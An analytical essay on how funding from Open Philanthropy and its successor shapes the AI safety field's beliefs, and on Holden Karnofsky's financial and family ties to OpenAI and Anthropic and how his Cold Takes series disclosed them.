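Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, academics who studied the field's culture from outside, argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They identify four practices that sustain it: community-building through online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. On this account, the Worldviews Contest helped sustain the community, even though its purpose was to find people who disagreed.

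Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computing student who joins a campus group to discuss the ethics of technology. The student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI, and takes a job building language models. Later, the student realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments. The example shows how persuasion and selection can happen together. Students who find the book silly probably don't come back, so the group becomes more united even if everyone in it has thought carefully.

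The notes to a podcast interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, go further and attribute the community's survival to a "spiral of reproduced urgency". That is harder to establish, because people who study a real emergency would also train students, hold meetings and tell one another that time was short. Research on how a community keeps itself going can explain why its members agree, but it can't show whether they are right.

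The Future Fund committed large sums to organisations in the field in 2022, then collapsed. Ahmed and colleagues found the community still going strong afterwards, which is weak evidence against the idea that people held their views only as long as someone paid them to. But Open Philanthropy was still funding the same kind of work, so nobody has seen what the field would believe without a large and sympathetic funder.

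By late 2025, the worry about dependence on that funder had become more specific. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, and that a small circle of like-minded donors also funded many of the programmes that train new researchers. Funders and researchers often lived and worked in the same few buildings, where people might easily mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so the article, like the critic's essay, is evidence that recipients can complain in public, but neither piece shows how many have chosen not to.

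The article's clearest example of possible pressure concerns the choice of research topics. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, had attracted many new researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, made a similar point as a joke: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." But students might also choose the subject because it is interesting, or because AI companies hire people who know it. A better test of funders' influence would be to see who keeps working on it when funding shifts to other topics. Google DeepMind had already scaled back some of its work on it.

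More donors would reduce the dependence only if they made their own decisions. Coefficient Giving now invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to pay into its funds, according to Transformer. These donors add money to the field but not another judgment about where it should go. As with the ten people and the essay, five donors who rely on the same adviser contribute only one opinion.

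In *Just Giving*, the political philosopher Rob Reich criticises large foundations for exercising private power over public matters with little accountability. He also defends them on the grounds that they can pay for risky, long-term experiments that companies and governments neglect, and let the public decide later whether to adopt what works. Open Philanthropy's early spending on AI fits this defence well. But an experiment is useful only if somebody can report that it has failed, and that becomes difficult when most people qualified to judge it depend on the same funder.

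In *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Emma Saunders-Hastings is concerned with the unequal relationships that giving can create, even when the gifts do good. Her concern applies even to considerate funders, whose good intentions can't entirely remove the pressure on grantees. A grantee who has never been threatened still knows who will decide next year's budget, and may soften a criticism for that reason.

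In a 2025 forum discussion, someone speaking from Open Philanthropy's side complained that it had very little control over the effective altruism community. It could withhold funding, but only after the fact and with great damage to the community's reputation. The complaint is fair about individual behaviour, which a grantmaker can hardly supervise. It applies less to beliefs, because a funder can change the mix of views in a field through its choice of grants without controlling anyone.

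### If Karnofsky had kept quiet

This doesn't mean Karnofsky should have kept his views to himself. If he had, Open Philanthropy would still have made its grants on the same assumptions, and applicants would have had to guess at them from past grants and gossip. People with friends on the staff would have guessed best. Others might have hidden doubts that some of the staff shared, for fear of losing a grant. The selection in the example of the hundred groups would still have happened, and outsiders would have found it harder to notice.

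Publishing the judges' estimates showed that Open Philanthropy's own employees disagreed widely about how dangerous AI was. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 5 percent to 50 percent, and moving from the lowest to the highest takes a Bayes factor of 19. An applicant who thought the risk was 5 percent could see that at least one judge agreed, and a critic could see which numbers an argument had to change.

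Applicants who want to please a funder can learn what to write from its published worldview, though they would try to find out anyway. Open Philanthropy could have reduced this problem by also publishing how often it funded applicants who disagreed with its views on AI. Readers could then have used those figures to correct for selection.

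## The author's and the funder's interests in AI companies

Karnofsky and his funder both had close ties to companies that build advanced AI, so readers of the series need to know what they stood to gain. Karnofsky had a conflict of interest when he published it, in the sense that his circumstances could have biased his judgement, and the conflict has grown enormously since. We can't tell from this alone whether it distorted anything he wrote.

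### A grant, a board seat and a shared house

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In response, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

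In the write-up, Open Philanthropy discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also says it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the best companies to get involved with, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It doesn't say which advisers, so Amodei and Christiano may have helped to recommend OpenAI. Readers of the page in 2017 had enough information to ask whether they did.

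According to critics within effective altruism, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default in August 2017 and recorded them internally instead. The critics also say it did not require staff with a conflict of interest to withdraw from grant decisions.

### Anthropic

Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), and Daniela Amodei worked at the company for part of that time. In late 2020 she, her brother and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial. Her brother became Anthropic's chief executive and she became its president. She and Karnofsky had married by the time the series appeared.

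Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India reported that he and Tuna had a stake worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. Early that year they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle to direct any large return to philanthropy and, as Tuna put it, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owned any of OpenAI.

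Personal profit is a weak explanation for the couple's interest in AI, because their stake was small compared with the roughly $21 billion that they and their foundation held. It is a more plausible explanation for Karnofsky's, because a founder's shares can easily become most of a household's wealth.

He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025. The company did not announce it, but he updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed the job to Mathews and Goldman. He reported to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer credits him with leading development of the version that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations, followed him in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who both now work for Anthropic, are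 two of the people who did most to write down the funder's case about AI.

### What the blog told its readers

| Place on Cold Takes | Date | What readers could learn about these ties |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Timelines" | 2021 | Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the source of many of the reports he cited |
| Acknowledgements on the series page | 2021 | He thanked "my wife Daniela Amodei" and credited Dario Amodei, without mentioning Anthropic |
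| *What AI companies can do today to help* | February 2023 | His wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and had equity in both |
| Guide to the AI posts | copy from April 2025 | Nothing about Anthropic |
| About page | copy from August 2026 | Nothing about Anthropic |

Readers who already knew who the Amodeis were could work out the connection from the acknowledgements on Cold Takes, but newcomers would have had to look them up.

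The disclosure in Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help* is much better. It is in the first footnote, on the sentence in which Karnofsky explains which companies he means, and he adds another disclosure where he links to OpenAI. Critics asked how he would handle the conflict if he worked on safety standards for the industry, which he was considering. He replied that he often opened meetings by mentioning it, and that he might decide he couldn't work on standards at all. His wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic equity. She had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. Two years later he was working on Anthropic's own standards.

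The omissions in the last two rows look like neglect rather than concealment, because Karnofsky had stopped prioritizing the blog and the press had reported his job at Anthropic. They still matter because courses continue to send newcomers to these posts. About nineteen months after he joined Anthropic, the Cold Takes biography was still out of date, though one added sentence would have corrected it.

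### The stock-market debut

In November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record for a debut, according to an Associated Press report on the news site KSL. That is 25 times investors' valuation of the company in the month Karnofsky joined.

The seven co-founders have said that they will give away 80 percent of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price. Their combined holding is therefore worth

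$112 billion ÷ 0.8 = $140 billion,

an average of $20 billion each. If Daniela Amodei's share is average, she would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. These are paper values and could fall a long way before anyone sells. In March, Transformer had estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion.

Outsiders know less about Moskovitz and Tuna's stake. The Associated Press reports that it went to an undisclosed non-profit but gives no current value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so the stake is probably worth far more than the $500 million Forbes estimated, unless the non-profit has sold shares.

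The transfer should stop the couple from profiting personally, but the money available for their causes may still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Until they name the non-profit, grantees can't tell whether a future grant depends on that price. Someone who has promised shares to charity may also find it harder to support a decision that would halve the shares' value, because the money would then help fewer people.

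The founders' pledge could create the same problem on a larger scale. If they gave 1 percent of the $112 billion to AI safety each year, that would be $1.1 billion, about twice what the thirteen funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity. Much of this money may go to global health or animal welfare. But if even a small part went to AI safety, people made rich by one AI company could become the main funders of the organisations that judge AI companies.

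Karnofsky has raised this problem himself. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer, he pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Reviewers who own no shares in Anthropic could therefore still hope for donations from its employees.

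### What critics infer from the ties

Critics suspect that people who own part of an AI company benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe AI will change everything, and that some of these owners have spent years spreading that belief. In their view, the series helped advertise an industry in which Karnofsky's household owned shares, whatever he intended.

The critics needn't think that anyone is lying. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, suggests that utilitarians, who judge an action by the total good it does, can easily persuade themselves that "self-serving actions are for the general good". Her examples are mansions and luxury restaurants, which some effective altruists have supposedly justified as ways of attracting rich donors. Similarly, someone who thinks the world needs a careful company to lead AI development could see that company's growth as a public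 service, and its shares as a way to fund more good works.

Critics have also accused Anthropic's employees of motivated reasoning about safety policy. Transformer gives the example of Karnofsky's argument for approaches that help companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He may be right that companies will refuse any measure that makes them fall behind their competitors, in which case a less demanding measure they adopt does more good than a more demanding one they ignore. But this conclusion would also suit someone with a large interest in Anthropic's success.

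These critics have identified a motive, but they haven't shown that it changed his views. Evidence that his opinions shifted as his interests did would help show this.

### The order of events

Karnofsky believed AI was important before Anthropic existed, so shares in the company can't have given him that belief. He was still doubtful in 2014, but by March 2017 Open Philanthropy was defending the size of its OpenAI grant partly by arguing that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years.

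However, this reply rules out only one source of bias. By 2017 Karnofsky was living with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. Those housemates are two of the three people he credits most for his thinking in the series. They may have persuaded him with good arguments. But he had far more chances to hear their case than a sceptical economist's, which could have biased him even without a financial stake.

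We also can't infer anything from the timing about Karnofsky's decision to publish, which came after his wife had co-founded Anthropic. In 2021 nobody could have known what the company would be worth, and Tuna says Moskovitz invested before it was clear that such companies would make money. It would be a mistake to assume that Karnofsky foresaw a $20 billion fortune when he wrote a blog post five years earlier. Still, few people had thought harder than he had about the thesis of the series, and if it was right, a leading AI company might one day be worth a vast amount.

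### Whether the calls for caution clear him

Karnofsky's defenders can point out that much of his advice would be bad for AI companies' business. In the series, he warned that people would be drawn to speeding up AI partly because it was lucrative. In 2023 he thought everyone would be better off if transformative AI took longer to arrive, and told companies that the fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers" they produced, the better. He has since said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocates would either lower the value of his wife's equity or leave it unchanged.

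The 2023 post contains a useful test. When an AI company describes a decision as good for humanity, Karnofsky asks whether the wish to "commercialize successfully" could justify it just as well. If it could, the decision tells us little about the company's motives. The same test works on his own advice:

| Advice to AI companies (2023) | Could a wish for profit explain it? |
|---|---|
| Avoid hype and put out fewer impressive demonstrations | Not easily |
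| Let people other than shareholders make the final decisions | Not easily |
| Decide in advance when to stop training more powerful models | Not easily |
| Make commitments, but generally not binding ones | Yes |
| Succeed at raising money and building cutting-edge systems | Yes |

The last two have ordinary explanations. Karnofsky thought the future was too hard to predict in enough detail to write binding commitments, and a careful company that runs out of money can't influence anyone. He also admitted that he had no special insight into how to succeed as an AI company. The first three are better evidence of his sincerity, because they could have cost his household money. They aren't conclusive, since a company with a reputation for caution might gain from standards that its rivals would find harder to meet.

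Disclosure helps readers discount Karnofsky's advice, but it doesn't remove any bias he has. One argument for his taking the job at Anthropic was that nobody would see him as independent wherever he worked, because of his wife's position. That is probably true, and it explains why he lost little credibility by taking the job, but it also means other people have to do the independent checking.

### Which parts of the case need trust

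An interest in a conclusion does not make it false, but it matters more when others cannot check the conclusion for themselves. If an estate agent says that a roof is sound, the buyer can go up a ladder and look. The buyer has no similar way to check the agent's opinion that prices in the street are bound to rise.

Readers can check much of the argument for explosive growth without trusting Karnofsky. They can solve the equation and see which values of e produce runaway growth. They can also look up how fast ideas are getting harder to find, and read Jones's objections about bottlenecks.

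Checking Karnofsky's claims also shows which come from growth models and which are his opinion. On the main page of the series, he overstates what the models imply about automating research alone. In a footnote to a supplement, which is in the Cold Takes PDF, he explains more precisely that most models imply explosive growth when AI automates both research and the production of goods, then says he thinks automating research alone would be enough. A reader can find and correct the overstatement without asking why he made it.

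The probabilities are harder to check. Karnofsky's one sixth for the galactic sense of the title depends on two halves that are only his rough judgments. A reader who suspected that he overestimated both, and used one quarter for each, would get

2/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 ≈ 4 percent.

No published calculation shows which is better, so anyone who accepts the halves is relying on Karnofsky's judgement. He warned about leaving AI forecasts to the people who build AI, and that warning now applies to him because he works for an AI company.

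Judgments about which companies are careful require the most trust from readers, because they depend on conversations and internal decisions that outsiders don't see, and they bear directly on the value of Anthropic's shares. Suppose a disinterested observer calls a company careful 80 percent of the time if it is and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. That praise has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, enough to raise a listener's confidence that the company is careful from 50 percent to 80 percent. An observer married to a co-founder might give the same praise 95 percent of the time if the company is careful and 70 percent if it isn't. The ratio is then less than 1.4 to 1, and the listener's confidence should rise only to about 58 percent.

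With the same invented figures, the spouse's criticism is stronger evidence against the company than the disinterested observer's, at 6 to 1 rather than 4 to 1, because the spouse would so rarely criticise a careful company. So if Karnofsky ever said publicly that Anthropic was being reckless, people should take it very seriously, while his praise should make much less difference.

Judgments of this kind can also fail without any financial motive. In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with it and was no longer aware of any clear disagreements with them. Less than four years later, some of the people closest to Karnofsky had left the company, in part over its priorities. The original judgment did not last even though Karnofsky had lived with one of OpenAI's researchers, sat on its board and planned to visit it every week.

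A company's decisions when caution would cost it money are a better guide to how careful it is. On Cold Takes in 2023, Karnofsky imagined a company holding back a dangerous but profitable AI system, and said he wouldn't want to run that company with "angry employees and investors" asking about their shares. He advised choosing employees and investors who would accept such a decision. Anthropic now has 5,300 employees, many of whom can't sell most of their stock until spring 2027, and anyone with a brokerage account can invest in it.
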